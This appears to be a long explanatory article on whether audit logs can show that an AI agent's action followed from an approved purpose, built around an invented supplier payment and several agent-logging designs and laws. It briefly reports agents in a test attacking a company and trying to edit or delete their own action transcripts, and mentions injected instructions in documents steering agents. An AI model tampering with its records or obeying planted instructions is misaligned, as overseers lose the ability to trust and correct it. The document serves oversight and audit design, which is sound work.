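# Can audit logs prove that an AI agent's action followed from an approved purpose?

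## What happens between an approval and its effect, and what a log records of it

An audit log is a record that a computer system keeps of its own operations so that people can check them later. Such logs now also cover AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that pursue a goal by operating other software. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents delete files, send messages and issue payments. Because such actions can be hard to undo, organisations often require a person or a policy to approve a stated purpose or action first. The log then contains an approval followed by an action. Researchers disagree about whether that can ever prove that the action followed from the approved purpose.

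Legislators have started to require the records without settling what the records must prove. Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to log its own events without human help, a duty that starts in December 2027 for the first group of uses. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that the article leaves open which records would settle a given claim. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for a user to keep real-time records of their actions. According to Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence when a single task passes through different companies' systems.

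Engineers and auditors disagree about what would supply the missing proof that an agent's action followed from an approved purpose. Some want a complete log that nobody can alter without detection. Others want records that would have been different if the action had been unauthorised. Still others rely on a gate that every action must pass through. A single payment can illustrate the disagreement.

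### One payment in four lines

Take an invented case. A finance manager approves the payment of Hald Ltd's March repair bill: 4,800 euros, to the account that the company has on file for Hald. An AI agent prepares the payment and a bank executes it. Afterwards the log contains this:

```
14:05:10  APPROVAL       finance manager: pay Hald Ltd, March repair
                         bill, EUR 4,800, account on file
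14:05:13  POLICY CHECK   passed
14:05:14  REQUEST SENT   payment request to bank
14:05:16  REPLY          success
```

This chronological log records what happened and when, but not which event led to which. Real logs may well record no more than this. A draft standard for agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many internet protocols, lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. Zhao found that these include the action requested but omit the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database call without the query or the returned data, and would count that call as covered but not recoverable. They also observe that current traces rarely represent retries and approvals as separate phases. The same four lines could have resulted if the agent had first tried to pay Hald at a different account,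 been blocked and tried again.

### From purpose to commit

The manager's purpose, which is the approved one, is to settle what the company owes Hald for the March repairs. The approval translates this purpose into data that software can store: a payee, a bill, an amount and an account. That translation can introduce errors. Luitel proposes that the provider keep the original request beside the structured version that the user approved, so that an investigator can compare the two.

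The agent then acts through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, written by the language model, that names a function and its parameters for the surrounding software to carry out. For Hald the function might be "pay invoice", with the payee, the amount and an account number filled in. *Janus* (2026), a design for recording agent actions, describes an agent with a payments tool as "a program whose next action is sampled". The same approval and the same invoice can therefore produce different calls on different runs. The model writes out the approved values again, whereas a form sends them straight through when a clerk presses "pay".

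The third component, the policy checker, compares the proposed call with the company's rules (a known supplier, an amount below the limit, an approval on record). This step is called policy evaluation. In many designs, a positive result produces a permit, a machine-checkable authorisation for one specified action. *OpenKedge* (2026), a system for controlling what agents change, calls its permit an execution contract. The contract specifies the permitted action, the resources it may touch and how long the contract is valid. A short-lived identity that can do only what the contract allows then carries out the action. A permit for the Hald payment might allow one transfer of 4,800 euros to Hald's account within the next five minutes.

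A dispatcher holds the credentials for the bank. It should check the permit, mark it as used and send the request. The moment of sending is the dispatch. The bank, an external system, then runs its own checks and at some point makes the transfer final. That point is the commit, and the money in Hald's account is the effect. Papers disagree on where to place the commit. *Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for agents, counts an external effect as committed once the request has been sent to the outside service. *From Evidence to Effect* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the receiving system check authority one last time when it commits, and considers the case in which a remote write succeeds but its reply is lost. For money, the later point is more useful, because a bank can refuse a request that has already been sent.

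The full sequence has more steps than the Hald log records. *AID-Guard* (2026), which authorises actions that one party delegates to another, traces nine stages from the root of an authorisation to its closure, with separate entries for the permit's creation, its use and the outcome. The Hald log has no line for the issue of a permit, its use or the bank's own decision.

Proposals for better records often use two cryptographic devices, digests and digital signatures. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data change. In an example of Zhao's, a mail gateway computes a digest of every attachment it delivers, and an auditor can compare it with the digest in the agent's record. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from data. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check who signed the data and whether the data have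 changed since. A record can carry both a digest and a signature and still be false. *CATP* (2026), a scheme for signed receipts about authorisation decisions, acknowledges that a receipt cannot independently prove that the host machine was honest or in what order it executed operations.

### Four links the log leaves open

Suppose that every line of the Hald log is accurate. An auditor who reads it still has to supply four connections.

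1. **Derivation.** The approval precedes the payment, and no entry ties the two together. The agent may have paid because of the approval. It may also have paid because a reminder in the company's mailbox told it to.
2. **Parameter integrity.** The second and third lines give no payee, amount or account. The policy checker may have passed a payment to the account on file while the dispatcher sent one with a different account number.
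3. **Use of the permit before the effect.** Nothing shows that the permit had lost its force by the time the bank acted. If it was still good, a second request could have gone out under it, and Hald would have received 9,600 euros.
4. **Commit by the external system.** "Success" may mean that the bank moved the money, or only that it accepted a message for processing.

Some systems already enforce part of this list as explicit conditions. In Li and colleagues' system, an agent may publish its work only if the approval matches the exact content and version, nobody has used that approval before, and every contributor's permission is still current. When a reply is lost, a separate recovery procedure checks whether the receiver applied the change, and leaves the case pending if it cannot find out. None of the publishing conditions tests derivation, because they require only that a matching approval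 exist, whatever the agent's reason for acting.

### Order and cause

The recorded times don't fill the first gap. The manager approved at 14:05:10 and the request left four seconds later, but that order doesn't show that the approval led to the request. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) defines a relation called "happened before" for systems whose parts run separately and exchange messages. An event *a* happened before an event *b* if both occur in the same process and *a* comes first, if *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*. If no chain runs in either direction, the two events are concurrent, whatever the clocks showed. Lamport also reads the relation as meaning that it is possible for *a* to causally affect *b*.

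Lamport's happened-before relation shows only that one event could have affected another. A chain of messages runs from the manager's approval through the agent, the policy checker and the dispatcher to the bank, so the approval happened before the payment in Lamport's sense. But the approval also happened before everything else the agent did after receiving it, including paying another supplier's bill at half past two, which the manager had not approved. To identify which payment resulted from the approval, one would have to know what the agent would have done without it.

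The relation seems more useful for ruling out causes, since an approval cannot have led to a payment if no chain connects them. But this holds only if the record includes every channel of communication. Lamport gives the example of a person who enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on a different computer. The system may order the second request before the first because it has no information about the call. Unrecorded communication like this is common in offices, where a manager can enter an approval after telling a colleague across the desk to release the payment.

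Some rules can be checked from the order of events alone. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats an agent's run as a partially ordered set of events, because separate agents, tools and users need not share one meaningful global order. In its example, an agent reads an outside vendor's document and a sensitive internal file, then tries to email an external recipient. Checking a rule against outside email after such a read requires only the order of the events. The claim that a payment followed from an approval is stronger than a claim about their order.

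Timestamps may not even establish the order of events. The approval tool, the policy checker and the dispatcher can run on different machines, each with its own clock. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of how intrusion detectors reason about time, states that two timestamps guarantee an order only if they differ by more than the sum of the two clocks' possible errors. If the clocks of the approval tool and the policy checker can each be off by two seconds, the three seconds between the first two lines of the Hald log do not establish which came first. The survey cites a 2007 study in which only about 74% of roughly 8,000 web servers kept within ten seconds of a reference clock. That figure is old, and a company that maintains its clocks should do far better.

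Much smaller timestamp errors can matter too. Sharma, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems*, ran a language model in a pipeline with each stage on a separate machine, and shifted the timestamps of one stage by known amounts. They saw no contradictions with shifts of up to 3 milliseconds, but at 5 milliseconds some messages appeared to arrive before they were sent, while throughput and outputs stayed essentially normal. They also found uncontrolled offsets of more than 600 milliseconds while setting up the experiment. The threshold of a few milliseconds reflects how quickly messages travel between neighbouring machines. An error that small would not make an approval given an hour before an action appear to come after it, but it could reverse the recorded order of the policy check and the dispatch, which software may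 perform almost back to back. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, warns that a policy event can appear later than the execution that depended on it. An auditor would then see a payment sent before its check, even though the check had come first.

One remedy is to number events instead of timing them. With Lamport's logical clocks, each process keeps a counter that it advances between its own events and whenever an incoming message carries a higher number. This ensures that an event gets a lower number than anything it could have influenced. But a lower number doesn't mean that an event could have influenced one with a higher number, so the numbering can correct the order of log entries without making it any clearer what caused an action.

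Burgess (2019), in *From Observability to Significance in Distributed Information Systems*, distinguishes the log of a checkpoint, which lists whatever passed through, from the log of a traveller, which follows one item along its journey. He finds that logging systems focus almost entirely on checkpoints. The Hald log is a sequence of checkpoint entries, so if the company paid two bills at about the same time, somebody has to decide which "passed" entry belongs to which "success" entry. Luitel's proposal to send a task reference with every request would make that easier by tying the entries to one job, though Luitel notes that the reference would not confer any authority.

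### What "authorised" can mean

Someone who calls the Hald payment authorised may mean that a valid permission existed when the payment went out, that the payment stayed within that permission, or that the payment happened because of it.

The line "policy check passed" does not by itself show that a rule permitted the action. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a control layer for agent actions, notes that without the policy and the system state at the moment of decision, a later observer cannot tell whether a rule permitted the action or no rule existed. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) finds that a log of only what happened, when, and whether the system permitted it does not establish whether the authority was still valid at the moment of use. For example, the manager could have withdrawn the approval at 14:05:13, just after the check.

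Luitel's main example concerns the second question. A user tells an agent to find a shirt under 30 dollars but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop saw a valid access token, which may have been issued under a general authorisation the user gave weeks earlier. So a permission existed, but the purchase broke the limits of the task. The agent provider, the shop and the payment service can each produce an accurate record of their part, but none of these records links the charge to the instruction.

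Zhao describes a case in which the answers to these questions differ in the opposite way. An agent emails a document to an outside address after a user clicks "confirm" in its chat window, but the server that issues permissions holds no grant for that email. The click may well be why the agent sent the email, but sending it still violated the firm's policy, which requires a grant.

The answer to the third question can also be no when the answers to the other two are yes. Suppose the manager approved the Hald payment and the agent sent exactly 4,800 euros to the right account, but a forged reminder in the mailbox triggered the payment. The permission was valid, the payment stayed within it, and the books would balance. The manager still has reason to worry, since the approval may have played no part in what the agent did, and the next forged reminder may concern a bill that nobody approved.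 *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, makes a related distinction. A refund of a card charge may be permissible and may succeed even though what the agent looked up beforehand does not support refunding that particular charge. The study judges agents by the information available to them before they acted. It does not assess what the model relied on internally, which the record of the run does not establish.

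## The view that a complete, tamper-evident log is enough

People who investigate an agent's mistake often don't need to know why the agent acted. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a production database. The investigators have to establish which command ran, which safety rule it was checked against and whether a human approved it. A log that contains these facts settles the matter if nobody has altered it. Supporters of tamper-evident logs generalise from such cases, arguing that most disputes about agents concern what happened and when, and that these disputes drag on mainly because one side wrote the records and could have changed them.

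That suspicion is reasonable because, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, the usual monitoring tools for agents assume that a single party writes and reads the log and can edit it. A company facing a large claim has a motive to edit it. The agents may also tamper with the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) starts from the incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators found that agents had tried to spoof, edit or delete the transcripts of their actions.

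A tamper-evident log is also easy to add, because a recorder can sit between the agent and its tools without any change to the agent's code. Sharif (2026) makes the boldest claim for such records in *Agent Audit Trail*. Sharif holds that a record "proves that an authorisation decision was made before execution" if it dates from before the action and its outcome field shows that the action could go ahead.

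The premise about most disputes has weaker support. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue from three scenarios, not from a count of real disputes. In one, a malicious instruction in a document leads an agent to a harmful action, and investigators face a question about cause because they must trace which document influenced it.

### How a chained log exposes an edit

The recorder builds the log in four steps.

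1. It writes each event in one agreed form. Software can store the same event as different strings of bytes, for example with the fields in another order, and each variant has a different digest.
2. It copies the digest of the previous entry into the new entry, and then computes the new entry's own digest. If *H* is the function that computes digests, then *d*ₙ = *H*(entry *n*), where entry *n* contains *d*ₙ₋₁.
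3. It signs the entry with a secret key.
4. At intervals it sends the latest digest, called the head of the chain, to an outside witness, who stores it with the time of arrival.

Suppose the agent paid Hald's bill into the wrong account, and the log has three entries. The digests here are invented and short; those from the widely used SHA-256 method have 64 characters.

```
1  APPROVAL      pay Hald Ltd, EUR 4,800, account ending 17
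                 previous: none     digest: 7c1e
2  REQUEST SENT  EUR 4,800 to account ending 52
                 previous: 7c1e     digest: b409
3  REPLY         success
                 previous: b409     digest: 2fd8
```

An employee who wants to hide the error changes "52" to "17" in entry 2. An auditor recomputes the digest of entry 2 and gets e65a. Entry 3 still contains b409, so the check fails between entries 2 and 3.

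A more careful employee would also write e65a into entry 3, whose own digest would then change from 2fd8 to, say, 91c3. Every link in the chain would match again. Signatures make this harder, because the employee also needs the secret key to sign the altered entries, but someone who runs the company's systems may have it. In that case only the witness's copy of the head exposes the edit, because the witness holds 2fd8 and the altered log ends in 91c3. Without that copy, nobody could tell that entry 3 had been removed either, since the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves.

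The witness can be a timestamping authority, which signs a digest together with the time, or a transparency log, a public list that its operator can only add to. It can also be a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only the blockchain works for parties who have not agreed in advance whom to trust, but they consider a chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Even a blockchain holds only the digest, so if the company loses the log itself, the digest shows that some log existed but can't be used to recover its content.

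Lodging every entry separately would be slow and expensive, so many designs group entries in a Merkle tree. The recorder computes a digest for each entry, then one for each pair of digests, and so on until one value, the root, remains. To show that an entry belongs under the root, the company needs to supply only one neighbouring digest per level, or about seven for 100 entries. An auditor could therefore check the Hald payment without seeing the other 99 entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues also link each batch to the one before. The value they lodge for batch *t* is *R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁), where *M*ₜ is the batch's own root and ‖ joins two values end to end, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap.

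Under data-protection law, a person may have the right to have a log entry erased. Sharif proposes replacing the entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the original digest. The next link can still be checked against that digest, but nobody can check what the entry contained.

### Two systems and their tests

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder that stores eight fields for every action: the call the model proposed, the policy evaluation, any human approval, the call as dispatched, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the software versions, and any delegation from another agent. Such a log would contain much of what the four-line Hald log lacks. An auditor could compare the account in the approval with those in the proposed and dispatched calls. If a forged reminder had reached the agent, the log would list it among the sources, but would not show whether the reminder or the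 approval led to the payment. The researchers deliberately left out the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning traces differ between model versions and because providers may forbid customers to log them.

The researchers tested the recorder by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone detected every reordering, and it detected edits and deletions at every position except the last event, which has no successor. With Merkle batches added, the verifier detected the tampering at all ten positions, because the altered event no longer matched the digest stored when its batch closed. This assumes that the intruder does not change the stored digests, and the researchers accept that an off-host copy is necessary to detect a log cut short after a break-in.

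They also created forks, in which a second recorder continues the same log with a different history. A fork resembles the careful employee's edit because both versions are valid when checked separately. The verifier caught all ten forks with outside anchoring and none without it. These results confirm that the construction behaves as designed, but they do not estimate how often real attackers would succeed, since the researchers chose the attacks and ran each test once.

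The structured fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search for policy evaluations returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a lookup by field returned just the correct one. The researchers caution that the difference partly reflects the search tool they used.

The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and stored 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. It therefore adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event, although the paper's summary gives the full system's totals as the added amounts. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, anchoring would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers measured the computation on a test network but assumed the fees and the currency's price.

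*CATP* focuses on the decision to let an action proceed. It works with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which can pause before a tool call and pass the call to another program. That program checks the call against the policy, writes the decision to disk with digests of the policy and the action, and only then returns permission. If the write fails, the agent gets no permission. A signed receipt issued later refers to this entry, so an auditor can check the decision offline. The receipt cannot prove the order of these steps, so the auditor still has to trust the host for that.

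The system gave the expected result in all 29 command-line tests, which included altered entries, reused receipts and wrong keys. One expected result was a failure to detect that somebody had deleted the newest entries, because the remaining chain still passes. In a log of 600 entries with an outside copy of the head at entry 400, an auditor could detect a cut to 350 entries but not a cut to 550. The released software prepares such checkpoints, but a company has to publish them itself.

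In another test of *CATP*, the tester held the signing key and signed receipts that contradicted the log entries they referred to. The verifier accepted five of them, including one with the wrong decision and one that named the wrong tool. The signatures and the chain were valid, but the verifier did not compare those fields with the log entries. After the missing comparisons were added, it rejected all five.

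The other test found that the software that translates Codex's calls joined the separate parts of a command with spaces. As a result, two different commands, one that prints "a b" and one that prints "ab", produced the same record and the same digest, and no later comparison of the records could distinguish them. The inputs were artificial, and the test did not show that Codex would ever send them. But a payment recorder could fail in the same way if it dropped the field that distinguishes two bank accounts.

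*CATP*'s checks before an action added a median of about 85 milliseconds, and verifying a receipt took about 174 milliseconds. The first figure covers loading and applying the policy and forcing the records to disk, so it isn't comparable with the other recorder's microsecond timings. Either delay would be hard to notice in the Hald payment, where four seconds passed between the approval and the request.

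### What an anchor time can establish

Brömme proposes anchoring digests of selected events, such as approvals, tool calls and messages between agents, on a blockchain, while the sensitive content stays with the company. The paper describes an architecture and reports no tests or measured costs. It is useful mainly for explaining what anchoring can prove. Anchoring can show that a record existed no later than the anchor time and has not changed since, but not that one message or action caused another. Even the order of records on the blockchain may reflect fees and network delays, so Brömme recommends a separate controller that numbers the events before they are anchored.

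For the Hald payment, an anchor time may not even confirm that the approval came before the request. If a company records one event per second and anchors events in batches of 100, the anchor could come more than a minute after both the approval and the request. It would show only that both entries existed by then, so a dishonest operator could have written the approval after the payment and placed it earlier in the batch.

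To rule this out, the company could get a timestamp for the approval from an outside authority before it sends the request. Sharif estimates that this takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, which is fast enough for payments. If both clocks were accurate enough, the authority's time for the approval and the bank's time for the payment would show which came first. This would support Sharif's claim that a record can prove an earlier decision. Without the timestamp, the field that marks a record as written before the action is only the recorder's own statement.

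A tamper-evident log can still contain false records. Brömme warns that a compromised logging system could suppress the real message and anchor a harmless one in its place. Bindschaedler and colleagues make no guarantees about entries written after an intruder takes control of the host, or about actions that never reach the recorder.

### What laws and draft standards require

The EU AI Act requires less than these systems provide. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs, mainly to help people identify risks and monitor the system. As Bindschaedler and colleagues note, it does not prescribe cryptographic tamper evidence. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system and intervene. Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign competent people to oversee it and must retain the logs they control for at least six months.

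None of the three articles covers any of the four links. A company might treat the manager's approval of the Hald payment as human oversight under Article 14, but that article concerns what the manager is able to do and does not require evidence that a given payment followed from the approval. Article 12 comes closest because it connects a human check to a result, but only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match.

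The duties also start later than many documents state. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act, partly on the grounds that technical standards were late. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the start for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education or credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Sharif's draft, dated 19 August 2026, still gives August 2026 as the start. An agent that only pays suppliers' bills would probably fall into neither group.

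The missing detail could come from standards such as ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Sharif still cites the second under its draft name ("prEN" marks a draft European standard) and says it requires record integrity, which protects the log but covers none of the four links. Sharif describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes rather than logging, so Sharif's mapping is a poor guide to what that standard requires.

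The Internet Engineering Task Force has two relevant drafts with different status. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposed ways to apply existing identity standards to agents. A working group adopted the text, and its successor is draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Zhao found that the minimum audit fields in this agent-identity draft omit an action's arguments. A log that records only those fields therefore does not provide parameter integrity and cannot tie the manager's approval to a particular payment.

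Sharif's draft, an individual proposal that no working group has adopted, would require much more. It makes chaining mandatory and leaves signatures optional. In high-risk systems, a record of the authorisation decision must precede every financial transaction, and the record written after the transaction should contain the earlier record's identifier. This gives the auditor a declared connection between the approval and the payment, which the four-line Hald log lacks. The draft comes closer to derivation than the other rules do. However, the identifier only shows which approval the recorder assigned to the payment, and the agent may still have acted for another reason.

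The draft only partly addresses parameter integrity. It requires the record of a tool call to contain a digest of the parameters sent. But in Sharif's own example, a transfer of 500 pounds, the approval record gives the amount and the name of the policy, and neither the payee nor a digest of the approved parameters. An auditor comparing the approval record with the tool call record could not tell whether the money went to the approved account. The draft also forbids storing the parameters in readable form, so the auditor would need the original data from another system to interpret the digest.

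For the use of the permit, Sharif offers an optional random number in each record, which lets a verifier spot a copied record. The number does not show that the dispatcher or the bank would have refused a second request under the same permit. For the commit, the record of a tool's response must contain a digest of the reply. The digest would preserve the bank's "success", but the auditor would still not know whether Hald had received the money.

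## The view that a record must distinguish authorised from unauthorised histories

Wang (2026), in *Can ODRL Compliance Be Determined from Logs?*, proposes a general test of whether a record is enough to answer a question, such as whether someone received a payment. Under this test, a log proves that an action was authorised only if every unauthorised course of events would have left a different log. ODRL, the Open Digital Rights Language, is a notation for stating what people and programs may do with data and other assets. Wang's text is a position paper written for a workshop on the language's future, and it reports no trial of the test.

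### The criterion and its proof

A history *h* is one complete course of events, such as everything from the manager's approval to the money in Hald's account, and *H* is the set of histories that could have happened. The observation *O*(*h*) is the record that *h* would leave, and *Q*(*h*) is the true answer to the question *Q* in that history. By this criterion, the records are enough to answer *Q* exactly when any two histories in *H* that would leave the same record also give *Q* the same answer.

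A record settles the question if some procedure *g*, which reads only the record, gives the right answer for every history *h*: *g*(*O*(*h*)) = *Q*(*h*). The proof has two parts.

- Suppose that histories with the same record always have the same answer. Let *g* return, for each record, the answer that its histories share. Then *g* is right in every history.
- Suppose that a correct *g* exists, and that *h*₁ and *h*₂ leave the same record. Then *Q*(*h*₁) = *g*(*O*(*h*₁)) = *g*(*O*(*h*₂)) = *Q*(*h*₂), so the two histories have the same answer.

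If even one authorised history and one unauthorised history produce the same records, no verifier that uses those records alone can always be right. It receives the same input both times and gives the same verdict, which is wrong for one of the two histories. More computing power or a more skilled auditor wouldn't change this.

A verifier could also guess or sometimes decline to answer. Behera and Payal (2026) derive a lower bound on such a verifier's worst-case error rate in *Post-Audit Mirage*. Suppose the verifier answers "yes" with probability *p*, answers "no" with probability *q*, and declines with probability *r*. These probabilities are the same in both histories because the record is the same. The verifier errs with probability *p* where the true answer is no, and with probability *q* where it is yes. Since *p* + *q* = 1 − *r*, the larger of the two is at least (1 − *r*)/2. A verifier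 that declines 20% of the time is wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two histories.

Behera and Payal present this as an application of standard statistical ideas, and they study whether an update to an agent will stay safe after deployment. They simulated 272 pairs of deployments, one safe and one harmful, over 50 rounds each. All 13,600 records matched byte for byte within the pairs, and nine decision rules gave the same decisions for both members of every pair. Because the researchers built the pairs to match, the result confirms that the simulation works as intended but does not show how common such pairs are.

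They then gave a monitor new reports of harm from after the update. With 20,000 attempted observations per run, it reached the right decision in at least 16 of 20 runs for each of the 544 deployments. A separate test varied how close the harm rate was to the permitted limit, how rare the affected group was and how many reports went missing. Only four of its 18 settings met the researchers' reliability standard within 20,000 observations. A new kind of evidence can distinguish two histories that the old record could not, but the auditor may need a lot of it.

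### Five histories behind the same four lines

One question about the Hald log is whether the manager's approval led to exactly one final transfer of 4,800 euros to Hald's account ending in 17. At least five different histories would produce the log's four lines.

| History | What happened | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| All in order | The agent paid because of the approval, and the bank made one transfer to the right account | Yes |
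| Other trigger | A forged reminder in the mailbox prompted the same payment, and the approval played no part | No |
| Changed account | The request left with an account number ending in 52 | No |
| Permit used twice | The dispatcher logged one request, but its network software sent the request again under the same permit, and the bank paid both | No |
| No settlement | The bank accepted the request and replied "success", but never made the transfer final | No |

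Each of the four faulty histories forms a refuting pair with the history in which all went well. Chaining and signing the log would not change this, because nobody altered an entry in any of the five histories. An auditor can still use the log to answer narrower questions. For example, a policy check came before the logged request in all five histories, so an auditor who considers only these five can safely conclude that the check came first.

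Better records would distinguish between the histories in this group. The next table adds fields cumulatively, one at a time, assuming every field is accurate.

| Field added | History it separates | Histories that still share a record |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | All five |
| Account number in the request as sent | Changed account | All in order, other trigger, permit used twice, no settlement |
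| Bank's count of requests received under the permit | Permit used twice | All in order, other trigger, no settlement |
| Bank's confirmation that the transfer is final | No settlement | All in order, other trigger |
| List of everything the agent had read | Other trigger | None of the five |

A company may not need all of these fields. A complete bank statement that lists every final transfer, with its amount and destination, would tell apart the changed account, the double payment and the missing settlement without the agent's log. Wang makes the general point that a record need not reconstruct everything that happened, as long as it keeps enough to distinguish compliant histories from non-compliant ones.

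The list of sources in the last row distinguishes the two histories only because the forged reminder exists in one and not in the other. Adding a sixth history, in which the agent read the reminder, ignored it and paid because of the approval, would again give two histories with opposite answers the same record.

The double payment is also difficult to rule out because the auditor must establish that something did not happen. In Wang's example, an agent obtains a licensed dataset that it may use for research but may not redistribute. A log with no entry for redistribution might not show that none took place, so the auditor also needs evidence about the other routes by which the data could have left. For the Hald payment, the bank statement has to cover every account the company could have paid from.

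Wang suggests that software could carry out this check. Given a finite list of histories, it would group them by record and look for groups containing both authorised and unauthorised histories. It would output either a table of verdicts or a pair of histories that the record cannot distinguish, with the missing evidence needed to tell them apart. A company could run the check on its log format before letting an agent make payments.

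### A typing of events and a relation between them

An auditor can use Wang's criterion to test a record, but the criterion doesn't specify what the record should contain. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a technical report by Jeroen Janssen, tries to specify this for yes-or-no questions about particular events, of the form "did an event of legal category *C* stand in relation *R* to another event?" The report excludes broader properties such as fairness.

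Janssen argues that a record can answer such a question only if it contains both a typing and the relation itself. The typing assigns the recorded events to the legal category. The relation might be that one item derives from another, or that an authority was still valid when someone used it. In the Hald log, the word "APPROVAL" is a rough typing, but no line records derivation, which is the relation the auditor needs.

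The report's main case concerns an information barrier inside a firm. Agent A may read a deal room, a store of confidential documents about a planned transaction. Agent B may send messages to the trading desk. Each action is permitted by itself, but the firm breaches the barrier if information that A read reaches the desk through B's message. A log of the two actions doesn't show whether that happened. A record could show it if it marked the deal room as confidential and the desk as off limits, and traced the content of B's message back to its sources. Janssen accepts that such tracing would still miss information that passes through a model's internal state, a summary that drops its sources, or a person who copies it from one screen to another.

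Much of the argument follows from how Janssen defines a bare log, which by assumption has neither typing nor relation and so cannot be used to answer questions that depend on them. The criterion also concerns procedures that work for every case, but an auditor usually has only one. If a complete log shows that Agent B sent the desk nothing after A had read the documents, then nothing crossed the barrier by that route, and the auditor does not need to trace a derivation.

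Digital forensics offers some support for the claim that ordinary logs lack the relation. *When is logging sufficient* (2025) notes that conventional logs contain no causal information and proposes "gretel numbers" to track it across several applications, for example to follow an attacker's movements.

Janssen has also planned an experiment in which three panels of practitioners in fields such as data protection, AI assurance and audit would judge the same cases, drawn from European enforcement actions over automated decisions. One panel would receive only a log of events, times and permit decisions. A second would also receive a graph that links each item to its origin, and the third would receive a record with both links and legal types. The questions would include whether protected data left the firm and whether a human could have intervened. Participants could answer yes, no or "cannot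 determine from this record". Two independent coders would establish the correct answers beforehand.

If the panel with the bare log did as well as the panel with the full record on questions about relations, Janssen would count the criterion as false or trivial. The July 2026 version reports no results, and recruitment was unfinished. A poor score for the bare-log panel would only weakly support the criterion, because the design withholds the information needed to answer the questions. Comparing the other two panels should be more informative, since it would show whether experts need to be given the legal types or can work them out from the links.

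### Missing fields and the verdict "undecidable"

Nian and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the fields of a log. They consider structural policies, rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval by the user". Checking a policy against a record gives one of three verdicts: comply, violate or undecidable. An earlier version of the idea appears in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011), which treats a log as a partial description of the world and gives each basic statement the value true, false or unknown.

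Their proposition is that the verdict must be "undecidable" if a field that the policy requires is missing from every step record in the run that could help to decide it. The proof is that a decision requires each of the policy's required fields to appear somewhere in those records.

For example, an auditor checking the rule that payments must go to the account on file needs the account number that the dispatcher sent. No line of the Hald log contains it, so the verdict is "undecidable", and more lines in the same format would not change that. Nian and colleagues propose to measure a record by the share of policies that an auditor can decide from it. Suppose the company has three rules: a check must precede every request, payments must go to the account on file, and nobody may use a permit twice. An auditor can decide only the rule about the check from the Hald log, so the log's score is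 one in three.

The researchers acknowledge that the proposition is not deep, and it depends on how one defines a required field. For example, an auditor does not need the account number in the request if the bank statement shows where the money went. Wang's criterion allows for such substitutes because it compares whole records. But a list of required fields is easier to check, and a log designer can use it without imagining every possible history.

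Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of experiments, all of which use tools that they built themselves.

To assess how prepared existing agents are for audits, the researchers used a report from *Agent Audit* (2026), a program that scans an agent's code for security flaws without running it. The scan produced 617 findings across six open-source projects and rated 269 of them critical. Tool functions that accept unchecked input from the language model accounted for 64% of the findings. The researchers reason that a system with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but the scan did not measure the records. The count may also overstate the flaws, since automated sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms in a further scan of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents another auditing tool, notes that a flaw found in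 code may be impossible to trigger in a real run. It reports that *Agent Audit* identified no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, another agent project.

The next experiments tested whether better records are practical. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It blocked all 48 attacks the researchers selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. Aegis also keeps a signed, chained record of each call, with its full arguments, output and policy decision. For the Hald payment, such a record would contain the account number in the intercepted call and would expose a change made before that point. It would not capture the full chain of delegation behind the call.

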